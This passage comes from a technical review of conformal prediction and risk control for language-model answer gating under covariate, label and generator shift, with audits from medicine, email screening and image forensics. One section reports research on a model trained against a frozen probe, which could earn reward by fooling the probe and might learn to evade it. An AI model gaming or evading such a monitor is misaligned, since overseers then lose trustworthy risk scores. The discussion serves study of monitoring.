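The effective sample size for the 100 questions above is 70. If the calibration set had contained only five hard questions, each would need a weight of 12 to represent 60% of the new traffic, and the effective sample size would fall to about 14. The next hard question would also have a weight of 12, or 10.7% of the total weight. That alone exceeds the budget, so the system would pass every hard question to a pharmacist until someone labelled more of them.

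Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wings, each with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials they fitted a regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled test points from the remaining half so that some inputs became more common. The target was 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted outcomes, and the weighted version with the true weights covered 90.8%. The weighted version's coverage varied more from trial to trial than the ordinary method's did without a shift. The ordinary method's coverage varied almost exactly as much when they tested it on unshifted data and cut its calibration set to the effective sample size.

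### Estimating the weights

Operators seldom know the true weights, but they can usually collect unlabelled inputs from the new task. The weights are commonly estimated by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of being new, the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) are proportional to the likelihood ratio. On the wing data, odds from logistic regression and from random forests both gave average coverage of 91.0%. This was an easy test, with five variables and a shift that logistic regression can represent exactly.

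For about 2% of the cases, the random forest assigned a probability of 1 that the input was new, which made the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. This problem matters more for text. An infinite weight can be correct, because p(x) is zero for a kind of question that never occurred at calibration, and a very large weight on the next case makes the system abstain. Capping the weights keeps the arithmetic stable but weakens that safeguard.

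*KMM-CP* (2026) attributes the instability of classifier-based weights to poorly calibrated probabilities and too little overlap between old and new inputs. Estimating the densities of the old and new inputs separately works badly when the inputs have many dimensions. *KMM-CP* avoids estimating either density by choosing weights that make the old inputs match the new ones on average in a feature space. But changing the estimator does not help where there are no old examples to reweight.

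We can calculate the effect of an error in the weights. Suppose the operator estimates the weights ŵ from separate data and scales them to average 1 over the old distribution.

1. The estimated weights are the exact weights for some other new task, whose inputs have probability ŵ(x)p(x). If the next case came from that task, its expected loss would be at most α.
2. The next case really comes from the distribution w(x)p(x). The total variation distance between the two is half the average of |ŵ(X) − w(X)| over old inputs.
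3. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is therefore at most α plus that distance.

*Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* (2024) uses the same average gap between true and estimated ratios in a bound on coverage. If the pharmacy believes that half its new questions are hard when 60% are, the error term is 0.10, and the guaranteed limit on the loss rises from 10% to 20%. The actual increase depends on how much the loss differs between hard questions and the rest. If it is 15 points higher on hard questions at the chosen threshold, the overall loss rises to 11.5%. A high-probability certificate computed with the estimated weights weakens by the same error term. For selective risk, the term is again divided by the share of cases answered.

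Sometimes a simpler variable than the full text is enough to compute the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues consider a case in which a low-dimensional cause, such as ancestry, affects a large set of genetic measurements, which in turn affect an outcome. If only the distribution of the cause has changed, the ratio for the cause gives the right weights for the measurements and the outcome too. Similarly, the pharmacy can weight questions just by whether they are easy or hard, provided that the questions within each kind are distributed as before. It then has one ratio per kind to estimate, but the weights won't correct for a change in difficulty within a kind.

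### Weighting by label

Weights can also correct for label shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, give the example of a disease that may spread but still causes the same symptoms. The weight for label y is q(y)/p(y), its new frequency divided by its old one. Since the next case's label is unknown, their method tries each possible label with its own weight and threshold.

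The pharmacy's version is simple because good answers never cause a loss. Suppose 24% of the model's answers were bad at calibration and 36% are bad now, and the bad answers have the same scores as before. Bad answers have become 1.5 times as common, so the loss at every threshold is 1.5 times what it was. A threshold that used to give a loss of 9% now gives 13.5%.

The operator can estimate the new frequency of bad answers without new labels. Suppose 70% of bad answers and 20% of good ones scored above 0.5 at calibration. If 38% of all new answers score above 0.5, the share b of bad answers satisfies 0.70b + 0.20(1 − b) = 0.38, which gives b = 0.36. The calculation works only if bad and good answers score differently. In general, the input distributions for the different labels must be linearly independent, so that none is a mixture of the others (Lecestre, 2025, *Non-asymptotic analysis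 of label shift quantification*). If bad and good answers score almost alike, a small sampling error in the 38% becomes a large error in b.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a wine-quality dataset after changing the shares of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Coverage closely matched the target with the true weights and was slightly worse with estimated weights. Their exact guarantee requires known weights. For estimated weights, they prove coverage only in the limit as the estimation data grow, assuming also that the weighted distribution of calibration scores has no jump at the cut-off.

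They also describe how to avoid weights altogether by calibrating each label separately. The pharmacy would choose the threshold so that at most 10% of *bad* answers get through. The loss then stays within 10% however common bad answers become, as long as their scores are distributed as before. But this rule is much stricter. With 24 bad answers among 100 labelled questions, it allows only one of them to pass, where the ordinary rule allowed nine.

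### When the premise fails

The proof of the weighted rule assumes that the distribution of the loss given the input is unchanged, and label weights require that the distribution of the input given the label is unchanged. A new generator or a new annotation policy can violate either assumption.

Suppose the vendor replaces the model while the questions stay at 70% easy and 30% hard. Every weight is 1, so the weighted rule returns the old threshold. If the new model is wrong on 34% of hard questions at that threshold instead of 24%, the loss is 13%, and comparing the old and new questions would not reveal the change. If the mix also moves to 40% easy and 60% hard, reweighting correctly accounts for the new mix and raises the estimate from 10% to 16%, but the true loss is 22%. The figures would be the same if the model had not changed but the pharmacists had begun to mark more of its answers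 to hard questions as bad.

Label weights can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the new model gives bad answers 36% of the time, up from 24%, but repeats its mistakes more consistently, so that only 40% of its bad answers score above 0.5 instead of 70%. The share of all answers above 0.5 falls from 32% to about 27%. The previous section's calculation then gives an estimate of 14% bad answers, and the operator loosens the threshold even though bad answers have become more common. A new annotation policy does not affect the unlabelled answers or their scores, so the estimate stays at 24% whatever the new rules are.

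Reweighting by a ratio over inputs and outcomes together would correct for such changes. *Conformal Counterfactual Inference under Hidden Confounding* uses such a ratio because an unrecorded cause can alter the outcome even when the recorded inputs are the same. But estimating the ratio requires labelled examples from both distributions. Unlabelled data cannot replace them in general, because two distributions can have identical inputs but different losses.

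### A lung-cancer triage audit

Even a correction that works as intended can hurt the people the system is supposed to protect. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined models that predict whether a patient with non-small-cell lung cancer will die within 24 months. The audit took models from one public collection of patients and applied them to another in which death was less common. Of the 123 patients with usable records in the second collection, 28 had died, a prevalence of 22.8%.

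For each patient, conformal prediction produces a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. If the set contains only "survives", the system releases the patient without human review. If the set contains only "dies", the system flags the patient as urgent. If the set contains both outcomes or neither, the system defers to a clinician. Li and colleagues count both flags and deferrals as review.

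A 90% coverage guarantee over all patients allows much lower coverage among those who die. Let π be the prevalence of death and C the share of dying patients whose set includes "dies". Overall coverage is at most πC + (1 − π), the value it takes when every survivor is covered. If overall coverage is at least 1 − α, then C ≥ 1 − α/π. With α = 0.10 and π = 0.228, this lower bound is 0.561, so the rule could leave "dies" out of the set for about 44% of dying patients and still meet the guarantee.

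Li and colleagues randomly divided the labelled patients from the new collection into three separate groups. They used 31 patients to correct the scores for the new prevalence, 31 to set the thresholds, and 61 to count who was released, and they repeated the division 200 times. Using the same patients for more than one step would have made the results look better than they were. The correction shifted every score by the same amount on the log-odds scale, chosen so that the average score equalled the share of deaths among the first 31 patients.

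The audit compared a model based on clinical records with one based on features computed from scans:

| Model and rule | Patients reviewed | Dying patients released |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical, one threshold | 100% | 0% |
| Clinical, one threshold after correction | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Clinical, a threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |
| Clinical, label-shift weights | 100% | 0% |
| Scan, one threshold | 47.8% | 41.1% |
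| Scan, one threshold after correction | 47.8% | 41.0% |
| Scan, a threshold for each outcome | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Scan, label-shift weights | 8.0% | 84.5% |

For the clinical model, the correction cut the review rate by more than half but led the system to release 39% of the patients who died. Overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so a hospital that tracked only coverage and workload would have considered the correction a success.

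The single threshold allows errors on about a tenth of all patients, whether they survive or die. With 31 calibration patients, it allows two to fall outside their prediction sets. Once the correction had fitted the scores to a population in which most patients survive, the system could cover the survivors easily, and nearly all the allowed errors could be deaths. About seven of the 31 patients died, so missing two deaths already means missing more than a quarter of them. The released deaths are about 9% of all patients, which is within the 10% budget. No guarantee failed, but the hospital would have been controlling errors as a share of all patients when it should have been controlling the share of deaths missed.

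Separate thresholds for the two outcomes prevented most of these releases, but mainly by sending nearly everyone to review. At α = 0.10, the rule needs at least nine deaths in the calibration set before it can exclude "dies" for anyone, and a calibration set of 31 patients has seven on average. Even with 61 calibration patients, the clinical model's review rate was 85%.

The label-shift result for the scan model is the worst in the table, with 84.5% of dying patients released. Li and colleagues do not assume that the two collections differ only in prevalence, and they treat this result as a sign of how sensitive the method is to that assumption. The audit covers one small cohort, excludes patients who dropped out of follow-up before 24 months, and reuses the same 123 people in every split. Its exact percentages therefore should not be carried over to other hospitals, but the arithmetic behind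 the 0.561 floor applies anywhere.

### Reweighting for language models

With text, a classifier can often separate old inputs from new ones almost perfectly, which makes the weights extreme. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose DS-CP, which changes the weighted rule in two ways. It turns each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and trains the classifier on those lists. It also replaces the next case's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives a single threshold for the whole batch of new prompts.

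The DS-CP experiments tested 16 open models on multiple-choice exam questions in 17 subjects. Each of the 272 ordered pairs of subjects used one subject for calibration and the other for testing, with a coverage target of 90%. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below the target on some pairs, and several did so on more than half. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and helped most where the shortfall had been worst. The prediction sets grew modestly, and some pairs still missed the target.

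Replacing the next case's weight has a drawback that these averages do not show. Under the original rule, a question unlike anything in the calibration set gets a huge weight, which leads to abstention or an uninformative set. Lin and colleagues deliberately remove that effect because it made the method useless under large shifts. Their guarantee is also weaker. Coverage falls short of the target by at most a weighted sum of swap distances, like those in the bound of Barber and colleagues. The bound holds for any weights computed from the prompts alone, however inaccurate, but bad weights can make the sum large, and even perfect weights may not make it zero. The sum is small when prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions, which is again a claim about the model's behaviour that cannot be confirmed from unlabelled prompts.

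DS-CP needs the new prompts in advance, as a batch. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses traffic that keeps changing. Its method re-estimates the likelihood ratios as prompts arrive and reweights the calibration data each time, aiming to hold the rate of hallucinations (false or misleading output) at α. It outperformed existing methods in tests on medical questions, WikiData and WildChat+, a new collection of real user prompts. Hu and colleagues bound the gap between the actual hallucination rate and α, and show that the bound approaches zero as the number of rounds and the calibration set grow. An operator is therefore least protected just after a shift, when the estimates rest on few new prompts.

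In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) assume that the new data contain only subpopulations found in the calibration set, mixed in unknown proportions. A classifier estimates which subpopulation each new input belongs to, and the method uses these estimates to weight the calibration data from each subpopulation.

The main test used photographs from 26 subpopulations in 100 random mixes, many dominated by one or two subpopulations. For one image model, ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.5% coverage over the mixes against a target of 90%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The average was close to the target because mixes that were easier than the calibration data offset harder ones. Weighting each input separately gave 91.0% coverage with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Weighting by the average estimated mix of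 the whole test batch gave 91.2% and 0.6 points, the same as using the true mix. When the mixes were milder, ordinary conformal prediction varied by only 1.1 points, and the weighted methods mostly made predictions slightly more cautious than necessary.

These guarantees can hold despite some error in the classifier. The batch version requires its estimated proportions to be right on average for each possible mix, not for each input. The version that weights inputs separately requires its probabilities to be right among inputs that receive the same estimate. Its proof also assumes that these inputs are exchangeable with the rest of their subpopulation. This assumption fails if inputs that are hard to classify are also hard to answer.

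For language models, Wang and colleagues dropped the subpopulation labels and weighted calibration questions by how similar in meaning they were to the new one. LLaMA-3-8B answered trivia questions and school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The aim was to flag a chosen share of the hallucinated answers. Over 100 mixes of the two kinds of question, weighting kept the share flagged closer to the target than an unweighted threshold did. This version has no coverage theorem. A parameter controls how sharply the weights favour similar examples, and in the photograph experiments its best setting ranged from 0.20 to 2.05 for a single model and score, depending on the target.

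### When to refuse a certificate

A system can keep its error rate down by answering almost nothing, so an operator may also want to promise a minimum amount of automation. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study when labelled old data and unlabelled new data can support promising both that the system answers at least a share β of the new questions and that at most a share α of its answers are wrong. Their procedure either returns a threshold with a certificate for both promises or refuses.

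These results assume covariate shift and depend on what the operator knows about the weights. If the operator knows only that no weight exceeds some limit, no procedure can reach the guarantee that known weights allow, however much data it has. Certification becomes possible again if the operator defines a set of cells beforehand and the shift changes only their proportions, such as the mix of easy and hard questions. The certificate then includes an explicit allowance for error in the estimated proportions.

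The number of labels needed grows steeply as the promised level approaches the best attainable one. In the simulations, halving the margin between the two roughly quadrupled that number. It was almost uncorrelated with the overall effective sample size (a rank correlation of 0.03) but strongly correlated with a similar measure computed only on the cases that the system answers (0.94). Large weights do little harm on questions that go to a pharmacist anyway.

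Liu and colleagues then ran 1,024 simulated settings. The procedure issued a certificate in 583 of them with known weights, but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates was wrong. Three simpler methods do not guarantee both promises, and each broke them more often than chance would explain in some settings: 662 for a rule that used estimated weights as if they were exact, 108 for a certificate without the minimum on automation, and 40 for weighted conformal prediction. The last two were not designed to meet both promises, but an operator could easily assume they do.

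In a test on real data, the procedure used labels from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to try to certify a system for NewsQA, which asks about news stories, but did not certify it. A later analysis estimated that the largest share of questions the system could safely answer was below the required minimum at every setting tested.

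## A change of generator or of risk score

Reweighting the questions cannot correct for a new generator, and the old threshold can break its budget even if the new model is better.

### A better model that breaks the budget

Suppose the pharmacy's budget is 5%. Its old model is wrong on 20% of questions and the threshold stops three quarters of those errors, so 5% of all questions get a wrong answer. The new model is wrong on only 10% of questions, but the same threshold stops 30% of its errors. The other 70% get through, so the loss rises to 7%.

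At a fixed threshold, the loss is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of its errors that score at or below the threshold. If the error rate halves but that share more than doubles, the loss exceeds the budget. Here the share rises from 25% to 70%.

On the same 1,000 questions, the old model made 200 errors, of which 50 passed, and the new model made 100, of which 70 passed. If the new model had only corrected some old errors and left the other scores unchanged, at most 50 errors could have passed. So at least 20 of the 70 are either new errors or old errors that now have lower risk scores, perhaps because the new model repeats them more consistently.

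The same risk score can work much better on one model than on another. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of several sampled replies vary, on four small models answering trivia questions. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 for random scores. They report an AUROC of 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.844 for Qwen3 4B, 0.823 for Ministral 8B and 0.752 for Gemma 3 4B.

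The old threshold is certainly safe in one case, when the model is wrong on less than 5% of the pharmacy's questions. The loss can never exceed the model's overall error rate, so such a model meets the budget at any threshold. A vendor's benchmark results do not establish that the error rate is that low on the pharmacy's own questions.

### The same model at another temperature

The generator can also change without anyone replacing the model. A provider may store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory, or change its *temperature*, which controls how strongly the model favours its most probable words. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, call the resulting change in scores "inference-time model shift". They tested eight small language models on four benchmarks under 12 settings, combining three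 precision levels with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0.

The audit used ordinary conformal prediction with a coverage target of 90%. Each candidate answer's score was 1 minus the probability the model assigned to it, and the prediction set contained every candidate with a score at or below the cut-off. A higher cut-off admits more candidates, so raising it is the cautious choice here, whereas for the pharmacy's threshold the cautious choice is to lower it. The table gives the eight models' average coverage at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5.

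| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The models' trained weights, the questions and the correct answers were the same throughout. On MMLU-Pro, the mismatched sets looked more useful than the correctly calibrated ones because they were smaller, averaging 4.0 options instead of 7.1.

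A calculation shows how temperature does this. For options one token long, lowering the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 raises each option's probability to the fourth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. In an example with two questions of three options each, the right option on both has probability 0.4 at temperature 2.0, and so a score of 0.6.

- On the first question, one wrong option has nearly all of the remaining 0.6. At temperature 0.5 the right option's probability falls to about 0.16 and its score rises to 0.84.
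- On the second, the two wrong options have 0.3 each. The right option's probability rises to about 0.61 and its score falls to 0.39.

A cut-off of 0.7 would include the right option on both questions at temperature 2.0, but only on the second question at temperature 0.5. The two questions started with equal scores, so rescaling the cut-off cannot undo the change.

Lowering the temperature always lowers the right option's score when the model ranks that option first, and tends to raise it when the model prefers another. With a 90% target, the cut-off sits near the 90th percentile of the right options' scores. On a hard benchmark, that percentile lies among questions the model gets wrong, where scores rise, so coverage drops. If the model gets well over 90% right, the percentile lies among questions where scores fall, and coverage can rise. The results on DBPedia-14 fit this pattern. Qwen2.5-7B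 was very accurate there, and its average coverage rose from 90.8% with matched calibration to 94.6% with mismatched calibration. Coverage for the less accurate Qwen2.5-3B fell from 90.0% to 79.5%.

Moving from a low temperature to a high one should have the opposite effect and hurt accurate models. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit precision but averaged over all four running temperatures, one model had 22% coverage on DBPedia-14 under the worst calibration settings. They found no ordering of the settings from safe to unsafe, and they offer no theory that predicts which changes will do harm.

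In the pharmacy, a lower sampling temperature would make repeated replies agree more often. Scores would fall for both right and wrong answers, and the old threshold of 0.42 would accept more of both. Salem and colleagues found that a new prompt template can also raise the risk above the budget.

### The most cautious threshold on a list

An operator who cannot control the settings may still be able to list them. In that case, Doula and Mühlhäuser propose calibrating separately in each setting and using the most cautious threshold, which for the pharmacy is the lowest. The guarantee follows in three steps.

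1. Let λ̂_c be the CRC threshold computed in setting c. When the system runs in that setting, the expected loss at λ̂_c is at most α.
2. The lowest of these thresholds, λ_min, is at or below λ̂_c for every setting on the list.
3. The loss never falls as the threshold rises, so the expected loss at λ_min is at most α in every listed setting, and in any mixture of them.

Step 3 fails for selective risk because selective risk is not monotone in the threshold. In that case, the operator can limit the choice to thresholds that Learn then Test certifies in every setting.

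On MMLU-Pro, the remedy brought average coverage to about 92%, and the sets grew only from 7.1 to 7.5 options. The increase was small because low temperature was already among the most demanding settings. On DBPedia-14, the sets for Gemma-2-2B grew from 3.5 to 6.0 of the 14 topics.

The labelling can be a greater burden than the caution. A multiple-choice benchmark has one answer key for all 12 settings, but the pharmacy's model writes a new answer in each setting. With 99 questions, a pharmacist might have to judge up to 1,188 answers, or fewer if some are the same.

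Pooling the calibration data from all 12 settings is no substitute, because it guarantees coverage only on average over the same mixture of settings. When the system ran only in the single setting above, pooling gave 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried to infer the current setting from the model's probabilities and apply only the thresholds of the plausible settings. This method must reserve part of its error budget for wrong guesses about the setting, and in the main test it produced larger sets than the simple remedy for every model and benchmark.

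### Generators that are not on the list

In image forensics, a detector of AI-generated images will meet generators that did not exist when it was calibrated, so its operator cannot list them all in advance. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) audits this case for a system that either accepts an image as real or abstains. The selective risk is the share of accepted images that are fake. The paper uses high-probability certificates with δ = 0.10, so the selective risk may exceed its budget in up to 10% of calibration draws even without a shift.

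Their highest failure rates come from a simulation with six artificial groups that had different error rates and score distributions. They calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. With the exact binomial bound, the risk exceeded budgets of 5%, 10% and 20% in 11%, 27% and 30% of runs. Another valid bound did slightly better, failing in 9% of runs at the 5% budget. When they mixed all six groups at random, at most 1% of runs failed. Both failure rates at the 5% budget are close to what the certificate allows, so the clear failures are at the two larger budgets.

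The average result on actual images was much milder. The data were 800 real images, plus 100 fakes from each of seven generators. Each run used four generators for calibration and the other three for testing. The binomial certificate failed in 2% of runs at a budget of 10% and in 6% at a budget of 20%, both within the allowance.

Behind that average, the failure rate depended strongly on which generators were missing from calibration. At the 20% budget, no run failed if at most one of the three hardest generators was missing. With two missing, 21% of runs failed, and with all three missing, every run did. There are 35 ways to leave out three of the seven generators, and only one omits the three hardest, so random selection would omit all three in about three of every 100 runs. The 100% figure therefore probably rests on very few runs. The low average is just as unreliable, because it depends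 on the worst combination being rare, and someone who wants to fool a detector will not choose a generator at random.

Zhou and Wang also tested a cautious fix, which computes a threshold for each calibration group and uses the lowest. In the simulation with a 10% budget, it cut the failure rate from 27% to 1%, but the share of cases answered fell from 62% to 2%. On the real images it removed every observed failure, but with a 40% budget the share answered fell from 70% to 3%.

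Groupwise calibration is so demanding because each group must be certified separately. With 200 examples per group, the binomial bound requires about 83 accepted cases with no errors to certify a 10% budget, or 39 for a 20% budget, and the hardest group rarely has that many. Even when it does, there is no guarantee for an unseen generator, which may be harder than any in the calibration set.

### Without labels from the new generator

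Suppose the pharmacy has the new model's answers and scores but no verdicts on them, and wants a rule that keeps the loss within α whichever answers are bad. Let r be the share of questions the rule answers. If every new answer were bad, the unlabelled data would look the same, so the rule would still answer a share r of questions and the loss would be r. A rule that is safe in every possible case can therefore answer at most a share α of questions. With a 5% budget, the pharmacy could do as well by answering one question in 20 at random.

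*Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves a similar result for prediction sets when a new sensor replaces an old one. Without labelled data from the new sensor, a method that guarantees coverage for every possible distribution must, in the worst case, return sets that contain on average at least a fraction 1 − α of all possible labels. Any more informative method needs an assumption that links the old sensor to the new one.

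One such assumption is that the same answer to the same question gets the same verdict whichever model wrote it. The operator can then weight each old labelled answer by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to decide how far a system may move from a trusted old model towards an untested new one. The method caps the ratio at β and generates outputs from the resulting distribution. As β increases, the system moves from staying close to the old model to behaving almost like the new one. The old model's labelled outputs are used to determine how large β may be, with a guarantee on the expected loss.

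The guarantee requires the environment to stay the same, and the method needs the probabilities that both models assign to an output, which many commercial providers do not supply. Long answers are also a problem because small differences in word probabilities multiply. If the new model assigns each of an answer's 100 words a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. A few such answers would dominate the calibration set.

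### A weak score is still valid

The guarantee still holds with a poor risk score, but the system may answer few questions. For a model that is wrong on 20% of questions and a budget of 5%, the table shows the largest share of questions the system could answer with unlimited calibration data.

| Score | At most 5% of all questions answered wrongly | At most 5% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every right answer below every wrong one | 85% | 84% |
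| Unrelated to correctness | 25% | 0% |

With a perfect score, the system gives all the right answers and stops when the wrong ones reach the budget. If the score is useless, a fifth of the answers are wrong at any threshold. The system can still keep errors across all questions within the budget by answering only a quarter of them, but it can keep selective risk within the budget only by abstaining on every question.

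Kotte gives the general limit for selective risk. If the model's overall error rate μ is above α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions, here 0.15/0.95 or 16%, however good its score is. For a loss of 0 or 1, any abstention beyond that minimum comes from errors in the score's ranking. On Natural Questions, a benchmark where Kotte's models averaged an 80% error rate, the system would have to abstain on at least 78% of questions with α set to 10%.

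In another part of their audit, Zhou and Wang used detectors of faulty machine sounds whose scores were weak, with AUROCs of at most 0.65. At budgets up to 20%, the certified rules abstained on almost all cases. An uncertified rule that tuned the threshold on the calibration data answered some cases but exceeded its budget in 20–68% of random splits.

### A replaced score is not

A new score can let more wrong answers past the old threshold. Suppose the pharmacy's score is the share of sampled replies that disagree with the answer given, and consider a wrong answer that the model repeats half the time. With ten replies, the answer passes the threshold of 0.42 if at most four disagree, which happens with probability 38%. With three replies, it passes if at most one disagrees, which happens with probability 50%. A new score that ranks answers better can fail in the same way, because it can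 still move wrong answers from above 0.42 to below it.

A score can also deteriorate without anyone replacing it. In the experiments on language-model tool calls in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a fixed threshold drifted as detector noise grew. At high noise, recalibration produced about half as many violations as fixed thresholds set separately for each role.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) studied the suspicion scores used by a system that screens email. The system intervenes when an email's score is high, and the guarantee limits false alarms, meaning interventions on legitimate emails. To hold the false-alarm rate to 1%, they scored 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration and let the system intervene only if at most 19 of them scored at least as high as the new email. They compared this rule with a threshold tuned on separate validation data, taking scores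 from a fine-tuned BERT classifier and from two general models that output a probability as their answer.

| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Bad email caught, tuned | Bad email caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

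The conformal rule met the 1% target for all three scorers, but with GPT-4o it missed over 40% of the bad email because of tied scores. GPT-4o's scores took only ten distinct values, and a threshold must admit or exclude all emails with the same score. One threshold gave 0.1% false alarms and the next gave 1.5%, so the rule had to use the first. Bista and colleagues would reject this scorer for a 1% target. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports similar plateaus in a reasoning model's verbalized confidence.

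More distinct scores improved detection. When GPT-4o's answers were allowed to vary at random, averaging three runs instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share of bad email caught from 28.5% to 73.2%, with false alarms still near 0.5%. The averaging is then part of the score and has to stay fixed after calibration. Breaking ties at random caught 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, which is awkward for an analyst who has to explain why only one of two identical emails was blocked.

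The number of calibration emails affected the spread of the false-alarm rate more than its mean. With BERT, the mean was 0.6% at every size tested, but the standard deviation over repeated samples fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails to 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. With 100, the system can intervene only if an email scores higher than every calibration email, so the threshold depends on a single extreme score. Bista and colleagues recommend calibrating on at least 1,000 legitimate emails and having people review everything until the operator has collected that many.

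After any update to the scorer, their procedure is to freeze the new version, collect and score a fresh set of legitimate emails, and recompute the threshold before deploying. Fresh examples matter most if the developers used the old calibration emails to build the update. A scorer trained on those emails will tend to give them unusually low suspicion scores, which would make the new threshold too low and cause too many interventions. Kotte proves that the guarantee still holds for a new score if the developers fix that score using separate data before calibrating. In that case, the operator can reuse the old examples by rescoring them, as long as nothing else has changed.

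### A score taken from the generator

When the risk score comes from the generator itself, changing the model also changes the score. Phillips and colleagues found that many of Qwen3 4B's trivia answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero because every sampled reply had the same meaning. No threshold can separate the right answers in that group from the wrong ones. An operator who switched to such a model from one with better-spread scores would find wrong answers with the lowest possible score, which even a strict threshold accepts.

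Adding a *probe* improved results in most tests. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer will be correct. But a probe is also specific to one model. Another model's activations have different meanings, so an operator who changes models has to train a new probe and calibrate again.

Keeping a frozen copy of the old model as the scorer separates the change of generator from the change of risk score. Any given answer keeps its old score, though the new model may write answers that the old one scores poorly.

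In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) put a frozen copy to a harder test by using its scores to train a model. Their probes read the activations of the original Gemma-3-12B-IT and estimated whether the model in training had properly retracted or corrected a false claim, and training rewarded high estimates. A model can earn such rewards by making better corrections or by making bad ones that the probe scores highly, and the second would make the probe useless as a risk score.

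They found little sign of the second. The trained model made 10% fewer false claims even without corrections, and its rate of successful corrections rose during training. The probes also selected equally good corrections whether they read the activations of the original model or the trained one, which suggests that their ranking still worked after training. That check used a single training run. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the labels that trained the probes and the final verdicts, so using a different judge might have revealed more failures. Prasad and colleagues accept that further training might lead the model to evade the probe.

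A threshold can also become invalid even if the score still ranks claims in the same order. A separate probe, which the training did not target, flagged false claims at a fixed cut-off of 0.7. It caught 56–61% of the false claims in the trained model's output, depending on whether corrections were inserted into the text as the model wrote it. The experiment has no matching figure for the original model at that cut-off, so it cannot show whether a threshold calibrated before training would have stayed valid.

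*Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) rewards a generator for making false claims that are hard but still possible to detect, then uses those claims to train a better detector. A threshold calibrated before a round of such training would afterward be applied to both new errors and a new risk score.

### When the generator responds to the gate

If a vendor keeps tuning its model to pass the pharmacy's gate, each new threshold may lead the model to give a new kind of answer. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) studies risk control when the deployed threshold changes the data. In *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) ask when coverage can hold once this cycle settles at a predictor that is the best for the data it brings about.

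Their answer depends on how much the data change when the predictor changes. Let D(f) be the distribution of cases when predictor f is in use, and let d(f, g) be a distance between two predictors. They assume that TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L · d(f, g), where TV is total variation distance, so a small L means that the data change little. If L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every such environment. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grow by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)², which is 4 at L = 0.5 and 100 at L = 0.9.

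Calibration has to come after the last round of retraining. Suppose retraining stops at a predictor f̂ within distance ε of the equilibrium, and the operator then collects fresh labelled cases with f̂ in use. The ordinary guarantee holds for D(f̂), the distribution of cases that arise with f̂ in use. This distribution differs from the equilibrium distribution by at most Lε, so coverage at equilibrium falls short of its target by at most Lε. Calibration data collected before the last round of retraining come from a different distribution and may have influenced the predictor. The operator still has to estimate L, for instance from how far the distribution shifted after earlier updates.

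## A change of annotation policy

The CRC guarantee bounds the expected loss, and the annotation policy determines what counts as a loss. If the pharmacy changes only that policy, the old threshold still lets through the same answers, but the old guarantee applies only to the expected loss as the old policy defined it, and the pharmacy no longer measures that loss.

### The parts of a policy

An annotation policy has five parts, and a change in any of them can change the labels.

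- *The question.* The pharmacist may have to decide whether an answer is correct, whether the cited page supports it, or whether it could harm a patient.
- *The evidence.* The pharmacist may see only the answer, or also the cited page or the patient's record.
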